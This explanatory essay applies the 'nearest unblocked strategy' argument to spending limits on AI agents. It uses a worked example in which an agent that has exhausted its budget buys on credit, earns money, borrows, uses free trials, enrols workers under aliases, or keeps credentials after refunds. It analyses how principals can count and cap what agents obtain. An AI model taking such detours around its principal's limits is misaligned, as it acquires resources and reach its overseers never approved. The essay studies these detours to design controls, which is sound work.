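# Spending limits on AI agents and the nearest unblocked strategy

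## Why forbidding one route to resources invites the next

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal, such as running programs or making payments, with little step-by-step direction. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. A principal who gives an agent a means of payment can also set a spending limit, which is a ceiling on what the agent may pay per transaction, period or task. Limiting spending is simple for a program that only pays bills, but harder for an agent that has a job to finish and some freedom in how to finish it.

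Suppose a small company asks an agent to build a database of its competitors' prices and lets it spend $100 on data and computing power. The money runs out with a third of the work left. The agent finds a supplier that bills at the end of the month and keeps buying. Only $100 has left the account, so on a literal reading the agent has kept to its limit. When the invoice arrives, the company adds a rule against buying on credit. On the next job the agent runs out of money again, finds a website that pays for small programming tasks, and does enough of them to fund the rest.

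Resources are anything the agent can use to get things done, including money, computing power, accounts, services, and the work of other people or agents. A route is one way of obtaining them, such as paying, earning, borrowing, buying on credit or accepting a free trial. A patch is a rule that someone adds after the fact to forbid or penalise one route, as the company did with credit. A limit is binding when it keeps the agent from using as many resources as its goal calls for. If the database had cost $60 to build, the $100 ceiling would not have been binding, and the agent would have had no reason to look for a supplier who gives credit.

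### The argument, round by round

In AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want, this pattern is called the nearest unblocked strategy. The standard account is *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the website Arbital by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders. Arbital's makers abandoned the site in 2017, and *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* reports that its public pages were later moved to LessWrong, a discussion site. The article is now also on the Alignment Forum. *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles*, a guide to the collection, dates the writing to about 2015 to 2017, before people gave language models budgets to spend.

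Yudkowsky claims that if a decision procedure ranks option X highest, and the overseers add a penalty they believe covers everything bad about X, the next choice may well be the option most similar to X that the penalty misses.

He illustrates it with an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. As it grows more capable, it plans to give people heroin, so its programmers add a 100-point penalty for any such event. It then turns to cocaine, to researching a drug that isn't on any list, to building a separate machine to administer the heroin, to paying humans to do it, and to advertising heroin for voluntary use, while the programmers keep adding penalties. Eventually it goes back to helping with the garbage, and all seems well. But later, when it has become too capable for anyone to edit against its will, it notices that it could alter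 human brains to produce their own opiates.

The formal version has the same shape. In round i the AI has a goal Uᵢ, a function that gives every option a score, and the best option within its reach is Xᵢ, which the overseers do not want. They devise a penalty Pᵢ and add it to the goal:

Uᵢ₊₁ = Uᵢ + Pᵢ

Here Pᵢ is a large negative number for the options it covers and zero for all others. The AI settles on a new best option that looks acceptable. Then the AI learns more or gains computing power, which widens the space of options. The best option under Uᵢ₊₁ is now Xᵢ₊₁, which closely resembles Xᵢ, with only the smallest change needed to escape Pᵢ. The overseers write Pᵢ₊₁, and the next round begins.

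The new option tends to resemble the old one, even if the AI has no wish to cause trouble. A later post, *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, considers an AI that maximises a reward and argues that the behaviour its overseers banned probably scored highly on that reward. Similar behaviours are likely to share whatever made it valuable. For example, if a rule forbids only buying data on an invoice payable in thirty days, the AI can still get the same data just as quickly by agreeing to pay in four monthly instalments.

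Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent scores a finished database at 100 and an unfinished one at 40, and subtracts a little for trouble along the way. Buying on credit loses 2 points and scores 98. Taking paid work loses 10 and scores 90. Stopping and reporting back, which is what the company wanted, scores 40. If the company adds a penalty of 100 for buying on credit, that option falls to −2 and the agent takes paid work instead, which still scores 50 points more than stopping. Raising the penalty to a million would not change this, because it affects neither the score for paid work nor the score for stopping.

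*Chaining the evil genie*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that defends constraints as a means of control, points out that overseers don't need to make a loophole impossible, only hard enough that other paths become preferable. In the example, the agent would stop if every remaining route involved more than 60 points of trouble. But a penalty discourages only the routes it covers, and the company has so far thought of only one route.

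The example also differs from Yudkowsky's formal version in a way that matters to whoever sets the limit. In the example, the website that pays for programming tasks existed all along. The company had failed to see that paid work was the agent's next-best option, and it found out the next time the money ran short. In the formal version, the patched AI behaves acceptably for a while, and the trouble returns only when a new option appears. The overseers could easily mistake the quiet period for proof that the patch worked.

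Yudkowsky deliberately makes the programmers' position rather comfortable. They see each plan before the AI carries it out, and the AI lets them edit its goal until the last step. The company with the database had less warning, since it learned of the credit from an invoice, when it already owed the money. But it could always rewrite the agent's instructions, and running up a bill with a data supplier would not change that. Yudkowsky allows that his own story might end without disaster if the AI kept checking every new kind of plan with its users and hid nothing from them, but he would not want to rely on that.

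### Whether the preconditions hold for money

The Arbital article gives three preconditions for the problem, and a spending limit meets some of them more fully than others.

A spending limit invites workarounds only if the AI chooses actions by their consequences, or at least runs a search that, when one option is blocked, may find a similar one that meets the same criterion. A script that works down a list of invoices and stops at $100 does neither. It has no representation of what the invoices are for, so once it stops, it tries nothing else. When an agent is told to finish a database and is free to choose how, much of its usefulness comes from trying a second source when the first fails. Unless something distinguishes an empty account from a dead link, the agent will look for a way around both.

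An agent does not have to plan well to find another route to resources, so its principal should not be reassured by poor planning. Yudkowsky imagines a very early chess program that keeps throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board for strange reasons. If that move is forbidden, the program may well throw the queen onto the left edge for the same reasons. An agent with a habit of buying more computing power than its task needs might similarly switch to another supplier if it loses one.

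The domain must also be rich, meaning that the options around X are too many and too complicated for anyone to be sure of having described them all. Tic-tac-toe is not rich in this sense. The centre lies on four of the eight winning lines, a corner on three and a side square on two. A designer who wants to keep a program out of the centre can check the other eight squares and be certain that none is equivalent to it, so one rule forbidding the centre will always be enough.

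A market economy offers an agent far more options than tic-tac-toe does. Credit alone includes supplier invoices, card balances, overdrafts, instalment plans and cloud computing accounts that bill at the end of the month. An agent can also get resources through loans, wages, gifts, introductory offers, other people's accounts, and other agents that may do part of the work if asked. Most of these convert into one another, so an agent that can get something to sell can use the proceeds to buy other resources. Sellers also keep inventing new terms, because they profit from letting customers have things sooner. In Yudkowsky's rounds, the AI gains options by becoming more capable, but in a market an agent can gain them overnight without changing at all.

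An agent that runs in a closed environment, with a single internal shop and no internet connection, has few enough possible actions that its principal could list them all. Yudkowsky similarly advises having AIs work within a set of permitted strategies, rather than allowing every strategy that isn't banned.

His remaining precondition is that the overseers cannot give the AI an exact definition of what they value in the domain. Chess does not meet this precondition. No human player can say exactly which moves win, but a chess program has an exact definition of which final positions count as a win, so nobody has to keep patching its criteria for good play.

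If the company cares only about the sum that leaves its account, the bank balance is as exact a test for a spending limit as checkmate is for chess. In that case, an agent that pays for the rest of its data out of its own earnings has done nothing wrong. The company starts adding patches because it turns out to care about other things that the balance doesn't measure: debts in its name, dealings with strangers that it never approved, and an agent with more reach than it had agreed to. These concerns are still much narrower than human happiness, and a short definition might capture most of them. Yudkowsky's wider argument, that human values are too complex for a few rules to convey, therefore applies less strongly to a budget than to his own example. Of the three preconditions, this is the one that a principal has the best chance of avoiding.

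This argument is reasoned from premises, and Yudkowsky reports no experiment. His only real-world evidence is the familiar observation that when a new law bans a profitable strategy, people often switch to a similar one that its wording doesn't cover. He calls the problem a foreseeable difficulty, which is a fair description. The argument gives a reason to expect a next route where the preconditions hold, but no estimate of how often an actual agent will take one.

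### Whether anyone would build such a system

The most serious doubt about the argument appeared in the comments under the article, from a reader called Paul, apparently Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who wrote for Arbital. He found the concern basically sensible but did not expect it to be a problem, because any design that suffers from it is likely to be unworkable for many other reasons. He thought reasonable people would mostly explore designs that work, or that fail for subtle reasons, rather than patch one that plainly could not work. A system that maximises X and excludes some bad solutions with an ad hoc penalty seemed to him "totally doomed", so he doubted anyone would ever build one. He argued that anyone who wants to maximise something that defies explicit definition has to build a system that does not maximise an explicitly defined thing.

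Christiano added that this was in some sense strong agreement with the article. The reply is evidently by Yudkowsky, since he promises in it to edit the article, and he also has trouble finding a proposition on which the two of them differ. The one he suggests is that the advanced agents that matter will be consequentialists, or will take the maximum of something over a rich space. He believes this, and guesses that Christiano would not, because "approval agents" are not like that.

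Christiano proposed approval-directed agents as an alternative to agents with goals. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes one, Arthur, who acts for a human, Hugh. Arthur estimates how Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Such an agent would hardly need a ban on credit. It would estimate what the company would think of the unpaid invoice, and do the same for the programming jobs, which no rule mentions.

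Yudkowsky bet that approval agents would also turn out to search for a maximum, once somebody worked out the architecture in more detail. The definition partly supports him, since "highest expected rating" is a maximum over actions. A strong search for it could find a purchase that rates well because the debt behind it is hard to notice, at least if the agent's estimate of Hugh's judgement also misses the debt. Christiano wrote in *In defense of maximization* that he had no credible concrete scenario in which the maximising seemed especially problematic. But he made a small concession on Yudkowsky's point, writing that he would feel more comfortable with approval-directed systems that did not apply their ingenuity to finding clever ways to exploit their users.

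Today's agents fit neither Christiano's picture nor Yudkowsky's very well. Developers train a large language model on text, then on feedback and tasks, and a principal gives it a goal and a list of prohibitions in ordinary language. Nobody writes down a function Uᵢ or subtracts 100 points for buying on credit, and to that extent Christiano's forecast was right. Yet the instruction "finish the database, do not spend more than $100, do not buy on credit" is a goal minus some exceptions, which is the form he thought no sensible person would choose. People write such instructions because they are quick to write and usually work. Yudkowsky's precondition requires only a search that tries something similar when it meets a block, not an explicit goal function.

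The objection does show that this outcome isn't inevitable. In the happiness story, a penalty is a number attached to a category of events, with no information about why the programmers attached it. A language model, however, has been trained on a good deal of text about why companies stop their staff from running up debts. Given a ceiling of $100 and a ban on credit, a new employee would probably gather that the company wanted to be told when the money ran out, and a model might gather the same. It might also take the two rules literally and look for the programming jobs. Which it does depends on how hard its training has led it to push to complete a task, and whether it has learned to treat a prohibition as a boundary or as a hint about what its principal wants.

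One commenter on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* was relaxed about this problem, and thought the people who patch today's chatbots know their systems well enough to tell when to fix the model instead, and how to write a fairly general patch. The comment gives no examples. It is also about developers, who can retrain a model that keeps finding ways around a rule. The company with the $100 budget will usually have bought access to a model someone else trained. If the agent reads its rules too literally, the company cannot fix the model, but it can rewrite the instructions, restrict the tools and accounts it provides, or stop using the agent.

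## Deciding what the limit counts

The company with the $100 budget wrote its first patch when an invoice arrived, having never decided what the $100 was supposed to measure. A spending limit can count the money paid out of the accounts it covers. It can count commitments, which also include whatever the principal has agreed to pay later. Or it can count every resource the agent obtains, no matter who pays for it or whether anyone does. A card limit counts money paid out, because payments are what a card issuer can see.

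### One job, four totals

Suppose the agent builds the database in a month, using a card with a $100 limit. It pays $95 by card. It also earns $60 from small programming jobs and spends the money on data, buys $150 worth of data on an invoice due next month, borrows $40 for computing power, and uses $80 of free trial credit from a hosting company. The limit counts only the $95 paid by card, so the agent is within it despite having used $425 worth of resources.

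| | Paid by card | Paid from any account this month | Paid or owed by the company | Resources obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card purchases | $95 | $95 | $95 | $95 |
| Earned and spent | $0 | $60 | $0 | $60 |
| Invoice due next month | $0 | $0 | $150 | $150 |
| Borrowed and spent | $0 | $40 | $40 | $40 |
| Free trial credit | $0 | $0 | $0 | $80 |
| Total | $95 | $195 | $285 | $425 |

The first two columns count money paid out. They differ because the agent kept its earnings and its loan in a separate wallet, which the card issuer can't see. The third column counts the company's commitments, which are the $95 it has paid and the $190 it still owes. It leaves out the earnings, on the view that the agent's customers supplied that money. The company might argue that it owns whatever its agent earns, which would bring the total to $345. Either convention works, but somebody has to choose one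 before the agent starts.

Even the $425 depends on the table's convention of counting each sum once, when the agent uses it. The agent first obtained $60 in cash and then exchanged it for data, and it did the same with the $40 loan. Counting both the cash and what it bought would bring the total to $525.

The columns also differ in when they count a purchase. Next month, $190 will leave the company's account before the agent buys anything new. A cap on payments counts those earlier purchases only then, when it is too late to refuse them. If the agent had made its card purchases first, a $100 cap on commitments would have had $5 left and blocked the invoice and the loan at the outset.

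### The routes one by one

Companies now sell services that let agents use each of these routes. Whichever route an agent prefers, the principal needs to know what would appear in the payment record and who would end up paying.

An agent can earn money by selling something to other agents. *Accepting payments*, a guide from the blockchain network Base, explains how to do this with x402, a protocol in which a server answers a request with a price and delivers once the client has paid. In the guide's example, a user asks an agent to set up a paid endpoint for market data at one cent per request. At that price, earning the $60 in the ledger would take 6,000 requests.

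Earnings that go to a separate wallet don't appear in the card record. If they go into the account the agent spends from, their effect depends on how the company enforces its $100 limit. If it puts $100 in the account and adds no more, every sale increases the amount the agent can spend. A cap on total outgoing payments stays at $100 however much comes in.

When the agent spends its earnings, the money comes from customers. The company still pays for the computing power behind the work, has to deal with complaints if the work is poor, and may lose data it never meant to sell. An agent that runs a shop exists to earn money, and its principal may be glad to let it reinvest what it earns. But the company in the example asked for a database and would be surprised to find that it was selling programming services.

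Agents can also borrow, though the evidence for this comes mostly from lenders. Floe Labs' *Agent Working Capital*, part of the company's documentation, describes a credit line that pays $9,500 into an agent's wallet against a $10,000 deposit. Both sums are in USDC, a digital token pegged to the dollar, and the deposit is returned when the agent repays. If the principal puts up the deposit, the loan gives the agent no more than the principal had already set aside. A simple count of outgoing payments could record the deposit as $10,000 of spending, although nobody has bought anything.

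A loan without such a deposit would add more. FF News' *Bank of Bots Emerges from Stealth to Launch the First Financial Infrastructure* (2026) reports a start-up's claim to have issued the first loan to an AI agent, using an identity system and a credit score built for agents. FinTech Global's *Natural lands $100m credit line for AI agent payments* reports that another start-up has arranged to borrow up to $100 million for its payment and credit products. That amount is available to the lender and doesn't measure how much agents have borrowed.

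The $40 loan raises the agent's wallet balance in the ledger and leaves the card record unchanged. The repayment appears later as a transfer to a lender, with nothing to connect it to computing power. If the agent borrowed in the company's name, the company has to repay the loan and any interest. A principal might still approve a small credit line in advance, for instance to cover the few days between buying stock and selling it.

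An agent can buy on credit without a lender if the seller charges later. Cloudflare (2026), which sells hosting and other internet services, announced that agents could open an account with it, start a paid subscription and register a domain. A person must first accept the terms of service, and then the agent can run up charges based on use. This works through Stripe Projects, a tool from the payments company Stripe that lets coding agents set up services from more than 60 providers. Billing by use is a mild form of credit because the charge comes after the service. It is also more contained here than the $150 invoice in the ledger, because Stripe by default caps each provider's charges at $100 a month.

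Under Stripe's developer terms, the account holder is the provider's customer, and the provider makes the charges. The account holder therefore bears the cost, even if no employee chose the service. Prisma, a database company that sells through Stripe Projects, counts charges for extra use against the same cap as its subscription fee. A principal should check whether each supplier does the same, because a cap on what a seller may charge to a card doesn't necessarily limit what the customer owes. Most credit of this kind is ordinary, since a predictable hosting bill at the end of the month is easier for everyone than a payment for every page view.

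In-kind transfers are resources that the agent receives without payment, such as free trials, gifts and the use of other people's accounts. Stripe gives "Add Turso auth and PostHog on the free tier" as an example request to a coding agent, and both are among the providers. Stripe's *projects billing* requires a payment method only before the agent takes a paid plan. An agent could therefore hold working accounts with several providers before the company has registered a card, and the payment record would be empty.

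The provider bears the cost of a free plan, usually in the hope of gaining a paying customer. Cloudflare, for example, offers $100,000 in credits to new start-ups that incorporate through Stripe's Atlas service, a thousand times the $100 limit in the ledger. The company running the agent may be left with accounts in its name and data on systems it did not choose. Still, trying a service on its free plan before paying is good practice, and a principal would normally want its agent to do so. Using somebody else's account is different, because the owner pays and may not have agreed.

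Finally, an agent can pass work to another agent. Circle's *agent marketplace* describes a catalogue where agents find services and pay per request in USDC, without subscriptions or accounts. The marketplace also offers a way to earn, since the seller receives each payment. The ledger has no row for work passed on, because the agent either pays for it in one of the other ways or gets it free.

When one agent pays another for a task, the payment record shows the price but not what the seller used to do the work. This is no worse than paying a contractor, and the company gains if a specialist does the job more cheaply. But the limit fails to capture total spending when the second agent has its own budget. Two agents with $100 cards can spend $200 on one database without either exceeding its limit. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a survey of how agents pay one another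 on blockchains, that delegating a task also passes on its payment obligations.

If both cards belong to the company, it can add up the spending on them, but it can't do the same with spending by another firm's agent. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, found that as agents begin to deal with agents outside their own organisation, the available controls are increasingly beyond that organisation's reach.

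### Putting a price on something free

The $80 of trial credit is the least reliable figure in the ledger because it is the value the hosting company stated in its own offer.

Reasonable valuations of the same free plan can differ widely. Prisma's free plan includes 100,000 database queries and half a gibibyte of storage per billing cycle. Its cheapest paid plan costs $10 a month and includes a million queries and 10 gibibytes. The free plan is worth $1 if valued by queries, since it includes a tenth as many, or 50 cents if valued by storage, since it includes a twentieth as much. But Prisma doesn't sell part of a plan, so an agent without the free one would have had to pay the full $10. The company running the agent spends nothing on the free plan. An agent that needs only a few hundred queries gets much less than 50 cents of value from it.

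The ledger's total is $345 if the credit is valued at zero and $425 at face value. A company that wants to count everything in dollars needs a rule for choosing the valuation, and replacement cost seems the most sensible one. Replacement cost is what the agent would have had to pay for something that did the job, and so what it saved by not paying.

It is also unclear which free resources should count toward the limit. If every public web page an agent read and every free software library it installed counted, the agent would exceed the limit within minutes. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes a system for controlling what agents may do with the things they acquire. The system excludes ordinary tool installation unless the installation creates an external account, a credential, a resource at a provider, or another agent or similar party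 able to act. A budget could use the same rule, which would count a free hosting account but not a web page.

Zhu and Wang's system also avoids the pricing problem, because it can limit the number of resources instead of their value. One of their example rules allows at most one active worker under a given controller, whatever the worker cost. The company could likewise allow two new accounts per job without pricing them, but it would need a separate limit for each kind of resource. For a worry that isn't about quantity, another rule allows the holder either to read sensitive data or to publish externally, but not both.

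### Zero prices and refunds

Zhu and Wang constructed several cases in which every payment is in order but the agent still gets more than its principal allowed. In the simplest, the agent may spend $20 on one isolated, read-only computing environment. It pays the right amount and the provider delivers an environment, but the environment comes with an administrator's credential that can act on outside networks. The payment record would be the same if the agent had received what it ordered.

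In another case, the rules permit one active worker, but the agent uses four aliases to enrol one free worker each, so it has four workers and has spent nothing. Zhu and Wang turn this into a general proposition that, for any positive spending limit, there is some set of rules about numbers or combinations that an agent can break through free acquisitions while staying within the limit. Free acquisitions add nothing to the total spent, so the total never reaches the limit.

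In their third case, the agent buys something that comes with a credential, such as a key to a data service, and later gets its money back. If nobody cancels the key, the agent still has access after the refund.

Suppose that $30 of the $95 in card purchases in the ledger went on such a key. The refund lowers the card's net total to $65, and the agent spends the $30 again on something else. The net total is back to $95, but the resources obtained have risen from $425 to $455. A cap on gross payments would have counted $125 and stopped the second purchase. It would also have counted both purchases if an agent had returned a faulty product and bought a working one, which is why many people would choose to count payments net of refunds.

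Zhu and Wang handle this by keeping separate records of the money, the delivery and what the agent can currently use. A refund changes the record of the money but not the record of usable resources. The agent regains room for another resource only when the system has permanently disabled the old one or has reliable evidence that it was destroyed, and the agent's own statement that it has deleted the key is not enough.

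A spending cap counts a flow, the total an agent pays over a month or a task. Zhu and Wang's record of usable resources instead counts a stock, what the agent holds at a given moment. An agent that rents one computer for ten days and then gives it up has the same stock on the eleventh day as an agent that never rented one. The flow matters for the company's bill, but the stock is the better measure if the company is worried about an agent having more reach than the company agreed to.

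These examples were built to separate one kind of check from another. Zhu and Wang do not present them as incidents or say how often an agent would end up in such a position. Still, a single example is enough to prove that a payment total cannot substitute for a count of resources.

How much of this the company needs depends on what it was worried about. If it cares only about cash, a cap on outgoing payments from all its accounts is enough. If it also wants to avoid debts in its name, it should cap commitments. In the example, if the agent had made the card purchases first, that cap would have blocked the invoice and the loan, leaving the agent with $235 worth of resources from the card purchases, the earnings and the trial credit. To limit the earnings and the trial credit as well, the company has to count accounts and services, including free ones.

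The more a limit counts, the harder it is to get the information it needs. The bank supplies a list of payments, but listing commitments requires someone to read what the agent agreed to. A list of everything the agent obtained will be incomplete unless something checks each acquisition before the agent can use it.

### Limits per payment and limits on the total

Once the company has chosen a quantity, it has to decide over what range to add it up. A rule that no payment may exceed $20 lets an agent make thirty payments of $19 and spend $570. Zhang and colleagues point out that the rules for authorising agent payments check the amount and recipient of each transaction separately, without counting cumulative spending, so a series of individually valid payments can exceed the boundary that the principal intended. Several agents acting together can also exceed it while each follows its own rules.

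Their criticism is a little too broad. The same survey lists payment systems whose rules can include cumulative limits, and some commercial products have them. Nevermined, which sells payment software for agents, caps the total charged over the life of a spending authorisation and can also cap the number of charges. For a single job such as the database, that is close to what the company wanted from its $100 limit.

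Totals that reset are looser. Stripe's *spending controls* limit new cards issued through Stripe to $500 a day by default. The daily total resets at midnight UTC, so an agent could spend $500 just before midnight and another $500 just after. Stripe also warns that its running total may lag behind purchases by up to 30 seconds. A program can place many more orders in that time than a person can.

A total may also cover less than its name suggests. Stripe Projects lets the user set a "global" spending limit, which Stripe says applies to each provider separately. A limit of $100 with three providers therefore allows $300 of spending. With the default limit and 60 providers, the theoretical maximum is $6,000 a month. Stripe shows spending across all providers in one place, so a principal can check the combined figure, but the global limit does not cap it.

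Stripe advises giving each provider its own limit and making the limits add up to the budget, such as $50 for one, $30 for another and $20 for a third. This keeps total spending within the budget until the agent adds a fourth provider, which has no limit of its own and may charge up to the global limit. The company would therefore have to set the global limit very low as well, and even then each new provider would slightly raise the maximum total.

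Counting by person or organisation avoids some of this. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* lets a business set limits for a cardholder as well as for a single card, so that a second card need not increase the budget. Zhu and Wang do the same for resources by pooling all permissions that share an issuer, controller and policy version, so a new permission does not restart the count. The pooling works only if the system can tell that two names belong to one controller. Their four free workers arrived under four aliases, and a count by name would have found one worker per alias.

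## Working out which route the agent will take next

Once the company has decided what its $100 limit counts, it can try to predict what the agent will do when the money runs out. Economists use shadow prices for problems like this. The shadow price of a limit is what one more unit of the limited thing would be worth to whoever faces the limit, beyond what that unit costs. If one more dollar of spending would help the agent's goal a lot, the shadow price is high, and the agent has a reason to go to some trouble to get that dollar's worth of resources another way. An agent that always picks the highest-scoring option will take a detour whenever the extra cost of getting each dollar's worth of resources that way is below the shadow price.

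### Five routes and four patches

The figures in this illustration are invented. The agent has spent its $100, and another dollar's worth of computing power would add $1.40 to the value of the database, as the agent scores it. That computing power would cost $1.00 by card, so the shadow price is 40 cents. The agent knows of five detours. Each dollar's worth costs 5 cents more on credit than by card, 15 cents more through earning, 25 cents more with a loan, 30 cents more through free trials and 60 cents more through asking strangers for gifts.

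These extra costs include a dollar value for effort and delay as well as any money spent. A free trial charges no money, so its figure of $1.30 per dollar's worth of computing power covers only the effort of signing up, moving the data and keeping within the quotas.

How much computing power the agent obtains depends on how quickly additional computing power loses value as the database nears completion. If each additional dollar's worth adds one cent less value than the one before, an agent using credit stops after another $35, when the next dollar's worth would add only the $1.05 that it costs.

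| Routes forbidden so far | Cheapest route left | Extra cost per dollar | Gain on the first dollar | Obtained beyond the $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Credit | $0.05 | $0.35 | $35 |
| Credit | Earning | $0.15 | $0.25 | $25 |
| Credit, earning | Loan | $0.25 | $0.15 | $15 |
| Credit, earning, loans | Free trials | $0.30 | $0.10 | $10 |
| Credit, earning, loans, free trials | Gifts | $0.60 | −$0.20 | $0 |

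Each patch moves the agent down one row. After four patches it stops at $100, although nobody has forbidden gifts, because a gift would cost it 20 cents more per dollar than the computing power is worth. If the company switched to a more capable model that was better at finding donors and writing to them, the extra cost of gifts might halve to 30 cents. The agent would then gain 10 cents on the first dollar and collect $10 worth of gifts, so the same rules would no longer keep it at $100.

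At $140 the limit would no longer bind. An extra dollar of computing power would be worth exactly a dollar, so the shadow price would be zero and the agent would have no reason to take any of the five detours. But if the effort of using a free plan is worth less than the card price it saves, the plan's extra cost is negative and the agent will use it under any limit. A principal who finds the agent on a free plan therefore can't conclude that the budget is too tight.

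The company only needs to patch the routes that are cheaper than the shadow price. It could ignore gifts until their cost falls, though the margin is thin. To deter the agent, a penalty must raise a route's extra cost above the shadow price. If the company charges the agent's score 30 cents for each dollar of credit, the extra cost becomes 35 cents, and credit is still worth using once the cheaper routes are gone.

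Raising the cap can do more than adding another patch. At $125 the shadow price is 15 cents, so earning only breaks even, and loans and free trials lose money. The company then only needs to ban credit, so the extra $25 replaces three patches. Just above $135, it needs no patches. With a $100 cap and no patches, the agent would have used $135 worth of computing power anyway, and the company would have paid a $1.75 surcharge for the credit. With the higher cap, the company pays by card and can see every purchase. Raising the cap doesn't help if the company set it because it didn't want an agent with that much computing power.

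In practice, routes also run out. If the supplier gives only $20 of credit, the agent takes the $20 and then earns another $5. This is one reason an agent might use several routes on the same job, as the agent in the earlier ledger did. Routes can also take a fixed amount of effort to start, such as opening an account. The agent gains only 55 cents from all $10 of free trials in the table, because the gain shrinks from 10 cents on the first dollar to 1 cent on the tenth. If opening an account took a dollar's worth of effort, the agent would give up after three patches instead of four.

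A principal can't look up any of these numbers but can estimate them roughly from the agent's choices. An agent that borrows at an extra cost of 25 cents, when it could have stopped, probably has a shadow price of at least 25 cents. If the agent doesn't ask for gifts, that is weaker evidence, since it may not have thought of asking.

### Next best and most similar

Arbital's name for the problem refers to the nearest strategy, while the table ranks strategies by cost. The nearest strategy is usually also the one with the lowest cost, since similar plans tend to have similar costs and benefits. If changing one detail of the credit plan never costs the agent more than 2 cents, then a plan that differs in three details still gains at least 29 cents on the first dollar, more than the 25 cents from earning. An agent banned from using one form of credit will therefore probably try another before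 it considers looking for work.

A ban on all credit from suppliers gives a different result. The most similar route left is a loan, since the company would again owe money, but the agent's next-best option is to earn the money. A company that went by resemblance would ban loans next, which would change nothing. Resemblance is a good guide to the agent's next route after a narrow patch, but a broad patch leaves only options that are fairly unlike the blocked one, so the company has to compare their costs.

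Small differences can also matter a great deal. A second supplier might offer the same credit terms but require a director's signature, so an agent acting alone couldn't accept its offer.

It helps to ask what the agent gained from the forbidden behaviour. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gives the example of a cleaning robot that rushes through its job and knocks over a white vase. Its owners forbid it to break white vases, and next time it breaks a blue one. Breaking vases is only a side effect of rushing, which benefits the robot and which the rule still allows.

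A comment under that post quotes a real case in which the new strategy looked quite different from the old. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame whose rules required each side to hold some ships back as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships as tenders so that they could trade places with damaged ships at the front. The organisers then slowed the exchange. According to Lenat, the rule changes created more loopholes than they removed, including one in which a damaged ship sank itself to keep the fleet agile. Both tactics stop a damaged ship from holding back the rest, but someone looking only for variations on the exchange would probably have missed the second.

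### What the agent's goal leaves out

The table shows costs as the agent scores them, and the company may score them differently. If the company would pay 50 cents to avoid each dollar of debt, then a dollar's worth of computing power bought on credit costs it $1.55 and brings in $1.40, a loss of 15 cents. The agent scores the same purchase as a gain of 35 cents because it leaves out the company's dislike of debt.

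*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a general model of an agent that optimises a goal omitting some of what people value. The model describes the world by L attributes, and the principal's utility U(s) is continuous and rises with every attribute of the state s. Resources are finite, so a state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost function C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a lowest possible value, or floor. The agent receives a proxy that rises with some of the attributes but ignores at least one, and it moves the world through feasible states towards the highest proxy score.

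The first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends up at its floor. If one were above its floor, the agent could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a better score, so the state would not be final.

This outcome isn't necessarily bad, since the gains could outweigh the losses. The second theorem concerns when they can't. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that, for any level of utility u, the set of states that satisfy the cost constraint and have utility of at least u is compact. Here that means the set is closed and bounded, so changing the world far enough in any direction either breaks the cost constraint or lowers utility below u. The condition holds for every u exactly when every such proxy can do unlimited harm, meaning that for any level of utility, a low enough floor on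 any omitted attribute guarantees that utility ends at or below that level. The condition is likely to hold when further increases in each attribute add less utility, relative to the resources they use, the more of it there already is.

In their example, a system recommends content, and the designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Total utility rises at first, then levels off and falls as the system takes resources away from diversity and well-being. The same happens whichever two attributes the proxy includes.

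For the company, the attributes might be data collected, cash in the bank, no debt, no unapproved dealings, and limits on the agent's reach. "Build the database and spend no more than $100" covers only data and cash. A patch that fully covered debt would add a third attribute, but the theorems would still apply to the other two. The table shows this when the agent moves from credit to earning.

The theorems fit this case only loosely, however, because they assume a proxy that always rewards more of what it mentions, and a database can be finished. The agent in the table stops after spending another $35 because more computing power is no longer worth its cost. An agent told to make as much profit as possible would fit the assumptions better.

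The harm an agent does also depends on how far the features it ignores can fall, as Neth shows with an example in *Against Proxy Optimization*. Someone values the sum of two features, x and y, subject to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither feature can go below zero. An agent that maximises x alone ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero. If both features started at 3, utility falls from 6 to about 4.25. If both started at 2, it rises slightly, from 4 to about 4.25. The harm is limited because y cannot fall below zero. A supplier that refuses to extend more than $20 of credit limits the harm from debt in the same way.

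Neth also objects that the compactness condition excludes any utility function with a lower limit. A company that can lose no more than everything it owns may well have such a function. But when Neth changes the example to use a utility function with a lower limit, the agent still sacrifices one feature for the other. The condition therefore doesn't separate harmless proxies from harmful ones, and a company that doesn't meet it may still be at risk.

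*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) later extended the result to goals that include every attribute people care about. It considers a proxy that rises with each attribute but trades them off at different rates from those people would choose. On the frontier of feasible states, no attribute can rise unless another falls. If people value some point on this frontier at η or less, then strong enough optimisation of some such proxy leads to an outcome they value at η or less. The paper's example is a restaurant agent with a budget for ingredients, whose goal includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. For some trade-off between the two, the agent would serve as many meals as possible and let satisfaction fall to nothing.

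An agent that knows the company dislikes debt can go wrong in the same way. If it subtracts 20 cents instead of 50 for each dollar owed, it will still score the first dollar of credit as a gain of 15 cents. Cross and colleagues prove that bad proxies exist, but they acknowledge that they haven't shown training is likely to produce them.

An error in the agent's goal matters only if it makes the agent misjudge the difference between one route and another. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Its scores are all wrong, but it ranks every option correctly, so optimising it does no damage. Similarly, if the agent overvalued every database by $10, the table would look the same.

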